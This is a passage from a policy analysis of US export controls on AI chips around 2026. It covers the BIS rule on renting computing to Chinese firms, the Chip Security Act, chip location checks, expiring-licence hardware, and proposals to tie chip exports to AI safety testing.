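*D* is fairly small for a company like ByteDance, which can return to domestic chips if the supply stops, but large for a government trying to build its own chip industry. If *D* exceeds *V*, that government will turn down the chips even with no conditions attached. The US government probably raised *D* in 2025 by stopping H20 sales in April, allowing them again in July and asking for a share of the revenue in August.

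Beijing admitted some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were furthest behind, which suggests that *V* was still larger than *D* for some uses. An exporter's remaining leverage is therefore strongest over the training of large models, which many safety rules would also cover. But that leverage extends to a limited number of chips and will shrink as Chinese designs improve.

Buyers could also choose American chips that required no such promises. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, less powerful Nvidia cards that comply with US export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Buyers can more easily refuse conditions that apply only above a performance threshold when the same seller offers useful chips just below it.

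The H200 case can't show whether China would reject a safety condition, because nobody proposed one. China's reported objections were about dependence on the United States and the growth of its own chip industry, and there is little sign that the screening or security terms deterred it. A demand to inspect models would have given China another reason to refuse.

How much the exporter loses from a refusal depends on the condition's purpose. A refused shipment still keeps chips away from the Chinese military, if that is the aim. But if the aim is to have Chinese developers test their models, a refusal achieves nothing, because they can keep training on the chips they have without promising anything in return.

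## The November 2026 US rule on how exported chips are used

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in other countries instead. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence for much of this rental trade. The rule covers how a chip is used as well as its sale, so an owner may need permission to take on a new customer years after the chip was delivered.

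### Renting as a way around the controls

As BIS tightened its controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this growth to data centers built to rent computing power to China, and suggests that some chips were also sent on to China illegally. In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not explain whether a chip that stayed in Malaysia but was rented to a Chinese company was "for" that company.

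The Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement on Chinese-headquartered companies to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether the requirement had lapsed too, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied. However, *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that the guidance did not require genuine data-center operators to stop using chips they already had, provided they otherwise followed the regulations.

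Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center business that Nvidia supplies, drew attention just before the new rule. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government had wanted to blacklist the company, and that Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal connected with it. Neither that account nor Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which relies on The Hill, establishes that Megaspeed broke export law. The rule appeared within days of the resignation, but lawyers had long expected one, so the scandal probably affected its timing at most.

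BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale interprets this unusual statement as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it.

### Section 744.24, step by step

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. BIS decides on applications case by case.

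The section covers indirect access, so renting through a middleman does not avoid the requirement. It also covers computing that someone else does for a restricted company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary when a tenant uses the chips to train or supply models for such a company. For example, a Japanese developer that rented a large cluster to build a model for a Chinese bank could trigger the requirement.

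**The threshold.** Dividing the threshold by the H100's TPP of 15,832, which the H200 shares, gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

A data center can therefore provide 757 of these chips to restricted companies without a licence, because the 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656 TPP, above the threshold. For Nvidia's newer GB300, the limit is 200 chips if BIS counts four-bit speed, or 300 if it counts eight-bit speed. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in the capped group import more than twice the threshold every year as a small order.

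Descriptions of the threshold differ on whether it applies to each customer or to all customers combined. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the introduction to the rule refers to computing provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies". Under a per-customer limit, a data center could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 757 H100s each, but under a combined limit the ten would have to share 757.

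The rule counts data centers together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one customer's chips among them. For example, if an operator provides a Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Oslo, neither site reaches the threshold of 8,000,000 TPP. If the sites are linked, however, the total is 14,248,800 and the operator needs a licence. A customer could still rent from several unconnected companies. Those separate clusters would be of little use for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but they would work well for answering users' requests.

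A later change in how chips are used can require a licence even if the chips have not moved. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, a sale that needs no licence under section 744.24. If the operator wants to rent 800 of the chips (12,665,600 TPP) to a Chinese company two years later, it must first get a licence from BIS. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty applies even to an owner that took no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the data center second-hand.

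A chip owner can comply with the condition only if it knows about it. When a sale needs no licence, the seller must therefore tell the recipient that providing restricted companies with computing above the threshold would require one, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must apply. The seller must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The nuclear suppliers' re-export condition similarly requires each buyer to pass on the same terms.

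Under US export regulations, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a seller gains little by not asking. BIS expects sellers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center does not provide enough information, the seller must resolve the doubt before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, advising that BIS will presume the seller knows of a forbidden use. Many operators may not have the information sellers need. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing rental contracts may give them no right to ask who their customers' customers are.

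Data centers that were already providing restricted companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Shipments already on their way had a separate 30-day allowance.

The section exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could be very valuable to Chinese shopping and video companies, and operators must report to BIS when they use it, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, and the operator's report would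 not show that a tenant had switched between them.

### Licences for particular countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Katten says the American recipient must file them, but Morrison Foerster says the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must.

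An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same chips. The American company must still comply with section 744.24 and get a licence if it rents too much computing to Chinese customers.

BIS's summary names only those five countries, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates. Shipments there need a licence unless every party is on a list of approved entities, which is consistent with the July 2026 rule for G42 and the other approved buyers. Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and restored older requirements for several groups of countries.

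The rule also covers chips that foreign companies design themselves. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made abroad through a third country. It also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" designers and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

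### How BIS could find a violation

Enforcement begins with chip sellers, which BIS expects to question data centers before each delivery. A seller that fears prosecution has good reason to ask, but it also wants the sale. After delivery, the data center operator has to report its own change of use, which would lose it a customer.

BIS's independent source of information is the end-use check, in which American officials visit a foreign company to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and are being used as promised. These visits require the host government's permission. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), if a government prevents a check, BIS automatically considers putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods slower and more difficult, or on its Entity List,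 which requires a licence for them. A company can therefore be penalised for its government's refusal even if it wanted the visit.

An inspector who visits a data center can count the chips but can't see whether the tenant renting them is Thai or Chinese. A technical check on location wouldn't reveal this either, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. To identify the tenant, inspectors would need contracts, payment records and account logs, and perhaps also the ownership records of companies in several countries.

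Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Import records would help find missing chips. Power use is less useful for checking tenants. A restricted customer at the threshold of 758 H100s would draw about 530 kilowatts, at 700 watts per chip, which would be hard to notice in the power use of a 100-megawatt site.

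Estimates of chip smuggling show how much BIS can miss even when chips physically move. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025, for the Washington think tank CNAS, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range means nobody outside the smuggling networks has a good count. Even the lowest figure matters for conditions on conduct, because 10,000 H100s are enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

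Prosecutors have brought some cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by falsifying shipping papers. The defendants were in the United States, and the evidence included goods and paperwork. When a foreign data center rents to a hidden Chinese customer, prosecutors have no shipment to seize and usually no defendant within reach. The Export Control Reform Act allows prison sentences of up to 20 years, but these are of little use against someone no country will extradite.

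### Blacklisting and loss of future chips

Against foreign operators, the more realistic sanction is to cut off supply. Whether that deters an operator depends on how likely BIS is to catch it. Let *G* be the extra profit from serving restricted customers without a licence, *L* the loss if BIS cuts off the operator's chips, and *p* the probability of being caught. An operator that cares only about money will comply if

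*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese tenants bring an operator $20 million more than other customers would pay for the same chips (*G*), and that losing the next generation of chips would cost it $200 million (*L*). BIS then needs a better than one in ten chance of catching the operator to deter it. While chips are scarce, the operator can easily find other customers, so *G* is small and compliance costs little. An operator that built its data center for Chinese tenants has a larger *G*, and may have a smaller *L* if it never planned to expand.

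The Entity List has a gap that particularly affects data centers. In 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of some listed companies, then suspended the extension. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS would have to list each affiliate of a listed operator separately, and the operator could try to buy through an affiliate that BIS had not yet identified. Section 744.24 covers corporate groups only to decide whether a customer is Chinese or from another restricted country.

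BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. This threat gives a country such as Malaysia a reason to police its own data centers, which BIS has far too few officials to do. But Malaysia has not agreed to admit inspectors, and nothing like the fallback safeguards in a 123 agreement would apply if its own checks stopped.

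The rule ends the 2024 approval scheme for data centers, along with its on-site reviews. BIS can still write similar terms into individual licences for the five countries, but outsiders will not see them.

### Whether export law covers a service abroad

American jurisdiction over the chips themselves is the less controversial part. US law applies to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology, and the November rule continues to apply that principle worldwide to advanced chips. BIS normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American content. Section 744.24 removes that exemption, so a controlled chip stays under the rule even when a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

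The harder question is whether BIS may license the rental of a chip's computing power. BIS used to advise that it could not, because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. The customer sends data and gets results back, and the chip stays with its owner.

BIS now calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". The 2018 act lets BIS restrict transfers within a foreign country to any listed end use, and BIS regulations define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. On this reading, the Japanese operator that reassigns 800 chips from Japanese customers to a Chinese one has made a transfer, even though the chips stay in the same building.

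Opponents can reply that the operator is the end user of its own chips and still uses them to rent out computing, so taking on a new tenant does not transfer the chips. They can also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that BIS supported. According to WilmerHale, Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers.

The change-of-use argument is weakest for data centers that have served Chinese companies since they opened, because their use never changed. BIS claims that this service was already illegal because, in its view, chips for a data center that rents to a Chinese company have been "for an entity" in China since October 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review calls the position retroactive. If the services had been illegal for three years, one would also expect BIS to threaten penalties for past service.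 Instead, it gives operators 90 days to apply and warns them about future supplies.

Operators who bought chips without any such condition have a grievance like India's over Tarapur. As the United States did then, BIS can enforce its position by withholding the next delivery, without needing a court ruling on the earlier terms.

A court may not settle the question soon, because the act exempts BIS rules from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. The best opportunity for a challenge may come when BIS tries to penalise a company. Congress could end the dispute sooner by passing the Remote Access Security Act or a similar bill. The act also exempts BIS rules from the usual requirement of advance public comment, and this rule is already in force while BIS takes comments on it until January 2027.

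### Could the same device carry a safety condition?

Section 744.24 has several features that a safety condition would need. It applies worldwide, binds later owners, requires sellers to pass the condition on, and treats an operator's refusal to provide information as a warning sign. A parallel section could require a licence whenever someone uses controlled chips to train a very large model without first agreeing to test it for dangerous abilities. But several parts would have to be written differently from Section 744.24.

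The trigger would have to measure the training run and not the customer's nationality. The present threshold limits capacity, meaning how fast the chips can compute. The amount of computation also depends on time. With TPP divided by the bit length *b*, and *t* in seconds, the most that a cluster can perform is

operations = (TPP ÷ *b*) × 10<sup>12</sup> × *t*.

Using eight-bit operations, a customer just below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold could perform at most 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time would take about 103,000,000 TPP, or 6,500 H100s running at peak speed. A safety rule could require operators to ask customers above a threshold of about that size about their training runs. It would also need to add up each customer's computation over time, because a smaller cluster can reach the same total more slowly.

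The condition would also need someone able to judge whether a developer had met it. An operator can look up where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, but it cannot tell whether a model is safe to release. A workable rule would have to specify the tests, who may run them and what result prevents deployment. The operator could then simply ask for a certificate. BIS already relies on independent laboratories to check H200s bound for China, although measuring a chip's speed is much easier than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

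Testing before deployment also raises a timing problem. The licence requirement depends on how someone uses the chips, and that use may be over by the time a developer has a finished model to test. The developer could then copy the weights to other computers and release the model from there. The November rule also removes the Diffusion Rule's separate licence for model weights, so to cover this case BIS would have to restore something similar or make the developer's promises about testing last as long as the model does.

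BIS could try something narrower without a new rule. Because it reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, it could license a data center on condition that its Chinese tenants test their largest models and share the results. The operator would then have to include those terms in its rental contracts. Tenants could refuse and use Chinese chips, but those that accepted would be the first Chinese developers to make a safety commitment in exchange for American computing. BIS's stated reasons for the rule include the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, one of the dangers such tests are meant to detect.

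Extending the condition to every developer would be harder to justify under export law, because BIS would have to treat untested training as a threat to national security or foreign policy even when a French developer used a data center in France. The condition would also reach only chips outside the United States, since export law doesn't cover an American company training a model in Virginia. A French developer could avoid the condition by renting chips in Virginia, unless Congress applied the same rule domestically.

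## Chips that report their location or need a licence to run

BIS relies on sellers, data-center operators and occasional visits to learn what happens to exported chips. Chips could provide some of this information by replying to signals in a way that reveals their approximate location. If they also needed regular permission to run, the exporter could shut them down after a breach. In December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks, or an approved substitute, for AI chips sent abroad.

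### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to make chips report their location and prevent them from starting up without a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other House members from both parties introduced that May, did not include the start-up requirement. Republican Senator Tom Cotton's version gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location checks on every covered chip.

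Later drafts were looser. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed a year and accepted other checks in place of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June its Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered similar text as an addition to the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under that text, an AI data-center chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" to show whether someone had illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo. Any of these would qualify:

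- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements, from an American company or another that the Secretary trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a chip's reply to a trusted server;
- any other method that the Secretary finds gives significant confidence.

An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore use a certificate to comply, without adding new technology, provided it kept secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

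The June text would also let the Secretary keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user. This resembles the inventory a government must keep under a nuclear cooperation agreement, and it might support a future condition on recipients' conduct better than the location check would. The requirement would apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would be covered only when it changed hands or, on BIS's broad reading of "transfer", changed use.

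The bill would not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, which shut chips down remotely; geofencing, which stops chips working outside a permitted area; or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. BIS would keep its other powers, so it could still try to demand such features in individual licences. The Secretary could waive the bill's requirements if they burdened American companies too heavily in competition with foreign chipmakers.

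FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the Act as a way to make export controls more effective. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reported that a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology did the same. Those companies might expect new business from the Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

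Some critics found the Act too weak. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an operator could hide evidence before the auditors came. This is a fair reading, though the Secretary could require short notice when writing the rule. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, but they are only maximums.

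By November the Act was in the Senate's version of the defense bill. The Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed from lawmakers to be included in the final package, according to anonymous sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, which they have done every year for half a century. Eastland describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it still seems to allow a choice of methods.

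### How a location check works

The check relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and gives the public key to whoever runs the checks.
2. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
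4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.

The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old answer and replay it. The time sets a limit on distance, since the message can't travel faster than light. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signals travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

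Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would take at least about 20 milliseconds to answer through fibre. An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but the chip would still have to be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

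Hanoi is harder, because it is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need an answer within 1.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip took to compute its signature. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance through fibre and back. That accuracy would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

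Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Cables take indirect routes and networks get congested, so a slow answer doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. An operator that wanted to cheat would need to make a distant chip look near, and relaying the server's request to it would only add time. But if the operator stole the chip's key, another device close to the server could answer for the chip, so the method depends on keeping the key secure.

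A smuggled chip is more likely to stop reporting its location than to report one in China, since its new owner can block the signals. The check would still show which customer had lost the chip, though not where it had gone. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company and installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors before shipping them to China. Weekly location checks would have revealed the move within days, and BIS could have refused the company further chips.

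### Whether location checks are ready

Nvidia already has software that does much of this. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026, installs an open-source program on a customer's servers. The program can read operating data but cannot change anything, and it sends the data to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from this data and from communication delays.

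On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use the tool. No law yet required this. The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to begin answering questions in Congress about chips reaching China. Nvidia will use the tool to verify chips' identity and location during BIS audits, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and will inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not announced a start date or a penalty for refusing.

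The system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions in use. It works on H100s and H200s, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older chips, the government would have to place more trust in the operator's servers.

Several reports cast doubt on the industry's claim that tracking might be infeasible. Foster, who sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out its measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to questions about his account. But CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop"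 and adds that prototypes already run on H100s. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips in its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Trade associations wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before the Act took effect. CAIS Action Fund replied that nobody could supply that proof without first deploying it. The associations' concern is reasonable where users are hostile, because Alphabet is tracking chips in buildings it controls, whereas a smuggler has every reason to defeat the check. CNAS warns that the security features in commercial chips are not generally designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Relying only on software changes would let the Act start sooner and cover chips already in use, but would do little to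 strengthen the chips themselves against such an attacker.

### Licences that expire

Unlike a reactor, a chip needs no fresh supplies to keep running. Engineers have proposed making chips similarly dependent by designing them to stop or slow down unless their owner keeps renewing a licence.

The exporter, or a body it appoints, would sign a digital permit for one chip, allowing a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature against a public key the manufacturer had stored permanently inside it. It would also generate a new random number for each permit to include, so the owner could not reuse an old permit. A counter would subtract each operation from the allowance, and when it reached zero the chip would stop or drop to a low speed. This is often called offline licensing because the owner can load the permit without connecting the chip to the internet.

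Permits would put a firm limit on computation. An H100 at peak eight-bit speed performs about 5.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 30 days, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need at least 19,500 monthly permits of that size. A data center that received 5,000 a month from an exporter would need at least about four months to complete the run. The exporter would not need to trust the center's count of its chips, because unlicensed chips of this design would not run.

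If permits lasted a year, a government that broke its promises could keep using the chips for months. Permits lasting a few days would let the exporter interrupt almost any large training run, but a diplomatic quarrel or a failure to deliver the next permit could also shut down a hospital's computers.

A permit would limit how much computing a chip does but not what the computing is for. A company with a large enough allowance to answer customers' questions all month could use it to train a model instead. CNAS describes a separate mechanism that would allow fast connections among only a certain number of chips. This would block large training runs but allow smaller jobs, much like the software in the withdrawn draft rule of March 2026.

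In October 2023, BIS asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models "with capabilities of concern" and suggested it might exempt chips with such hardware from some controls. CNAS similarly recommended exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions.

None of these designs is close to production. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms, using published work rather than new tests and taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari found that counting operations securely on the chip still needs research and has no working prototype. One estimate cited in the paper is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take 4 more years for enough of the chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

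There are three competing designs:

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many small locks | Thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each check the permit | Each circuit is physically exposed |
| One guard processor | A separate, sealed processor watches everything entering and leaving the chip | If the guard fails, everything does, and nobody has measured the cost in speed |
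| Existing counters | The manufacturer adapts counters that chips such as the H100 already have | Engineers built them for finding faults, and software can reach them |

Fitting the small locks onto a chip is much easier than keeping a determined owner from disabling them. Ansari reports a proposal for 10,000 locks of under 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use under 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or less than half a percent.

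Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, so long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA's seals work this way, since an operator can cut one but inspectors will notice. That standard suits a location check, because an inspector who finds a damaged chip can report it and the exporter can withhold the next order. It is less reassuring for an expiring licence, because the training run could be over by the time anyone found that the owner had disabled the counters.

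### What a chip could report about training

Chips can already identify themselves and confirm that approved software is running on them. Google uses this kind of check, known as attestation, to make sure nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers. The chip computes and signs a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the person checking compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version.

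A more advanced chip could sign a report on a training run, which might cover the number of operations performed, the number of chips involved, and the training program and data used. Inspectors could learn that a run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations without seeing the developer's code. A sealed part of the chip could also check the code or data and report only the result. But Ansari places proof that a training run complied with its rules among the least mature mechanisms, and reports from a few chips would not rule out training on others.

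Until then, data-center operators can estimate what customers are doing from the power use, network traffic and chip-hours they already record for billing and maintenance. Ansari reports that software trained on such records identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a developer divides training among several operators.

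Software that is 95 percent accurate can still mislead inspectors when the jobs they are looking for are rare. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs. If the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind, it will correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs, so fewer than three in ten flagged jobs would be training runs. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look, but they would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

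Attestation could only partly help show whether a model is safe. A chip could confirm that a model with a given fingerprint had taken a specific test and got a certain score, which would stop a developer from inventing results. It could not show that the test covered the right dangers, that the pass mark was low enough, or that the model would behave the same way with real users.

The report would also not cover a version of the model that the developer later trained further on other chips, because that version would have a different fingerprint and no test result. An exporter could try to address this by building chips that run only tested models. But the developer could move the weights to chips without that restriction, and anyone could run a published model on their own chips.

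### The dispute over backdoors

In late July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way around normal security that could let an outsider control the chip or take data. Nvidia denied it and rejected proposals for such features in future chips, arguing that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to the Taipei Times (2025). Days later Michael Kratsios, a senior White House science official, confirmed that the government was discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking. His remark showed that Beijing had reason to wonder about later chips, though it is not evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

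Nvidia's concern was partly commercial, since customers who distrust a chip won't buy it. Some security specialists shared its technical concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that the Act would create new weaknesses in the chips and in the American and allied systems that depend on them.

CNAS argues that the design of security hardware decides whether it helps or harms the user, and gives two examples. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, which gave officials a built-in way to read users' private data and had serious security flaws. Apple's Secure Enclave is a protected part of the iPhone that blocks unauthorised software and protects the owner.

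That answer is persuasive for location checks, because a chip that signs a random number reveals only its identity and a rough distance. The owner can know exactly what the chip sends, and open-source software makes this easier to confirm. But Fleet Intelligence collects more than location and sends the data to Nvidia. A foreign company could reasonably ask what else the data reveals about its business and whether the US government could demand it.

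The objection is much stronger against expiring licences. A shut-off described in the contract is not a secret backdoor, but it still lets someone in another country turn off the buyer's computers. Anyone who stole the signing key could run unlicensed chips, and anyone who blocked the licences could halt a data center. Publishing the design would let the buyer check for hidden functions but would not remove the shut-off. Ansari reports that some engineers recommend open designs for the guard processor.

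An expiring licence would also make a buyer's dependence on American suppliers explicit. Some buyers would accept that because they have nowhere else to buy. China could decide to go without the chips, as it did with most of the H200s.

### Which conditions hardware can enforce

In the table, "now" means that the methods exist, even if few chips use them yet.

| Condition on the buyer | What hardware could do | When |
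|---|---|---|
| Keep chips out of a forbidden country | Show roughly where a chip is, or that it has stopped answering | Now, against ordinary smugglers |
| Run only approved software | Report a fingerprint of the software | Now, if the owner has not tampered with the chip |
| Keep a cluster below a set size | Limit fast connections between chips | Software first, stronger hardware after years of work |
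| Keep a training run below a set size | Count operations and stop at the limit | After five and a half to eight years |
| Run a specified test on a specified model | Sign the model's fingerprint and its score | After years of work |
| Keep restricted companies from renting chips | Nothing by itself, because ownership is in contracts and company records | Never |
| Report accidents and misuse | Nothing, for most events | Never |
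| Release only safe models | Nothing by itself, because people must choose the tests and judge the results | Never |

Even in the first two rows, the hardware only supplies evidence, and the exporter still has to act on it. An expiring licence would come closer to enforcing a condition by itself, but it would take the longest to build, and its value depends on buyers having no comparable chips without the restriction. Ansari warns that a few companies will dominate chip production for only about as long as the licences take to develop. A government that wanted expiring licences in the 2030s would therefore have to pay for the research while it still controlled the supply.

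## Proposals to require AI safety rules of chip buyers

None of the US conditions on chip exports requires a buyer to test a model or hold back one that fails. Several researchers have designed conditions that would require this or could be expanded to do so.

The two earliest designs borrow from nuclear trade. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of states that regulate AI to a common standard and deny chips to states that do not comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which an international agency would certify each buyer's national rules. Two other plans rely on features of the chip: *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) and *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the think tank IFP, published by rebuilding.tech. The most demanding design is a draft treaty from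 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Anyone Builds It published the draft as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

| Design | What the buyer's side must do | Who certifies it | What exporters withhold | What they offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | The state regulates its most advanced AI to a common standard | An international organisation and the other members | Chips, cloud computing and advanced AI models | A share of AI's benefits |
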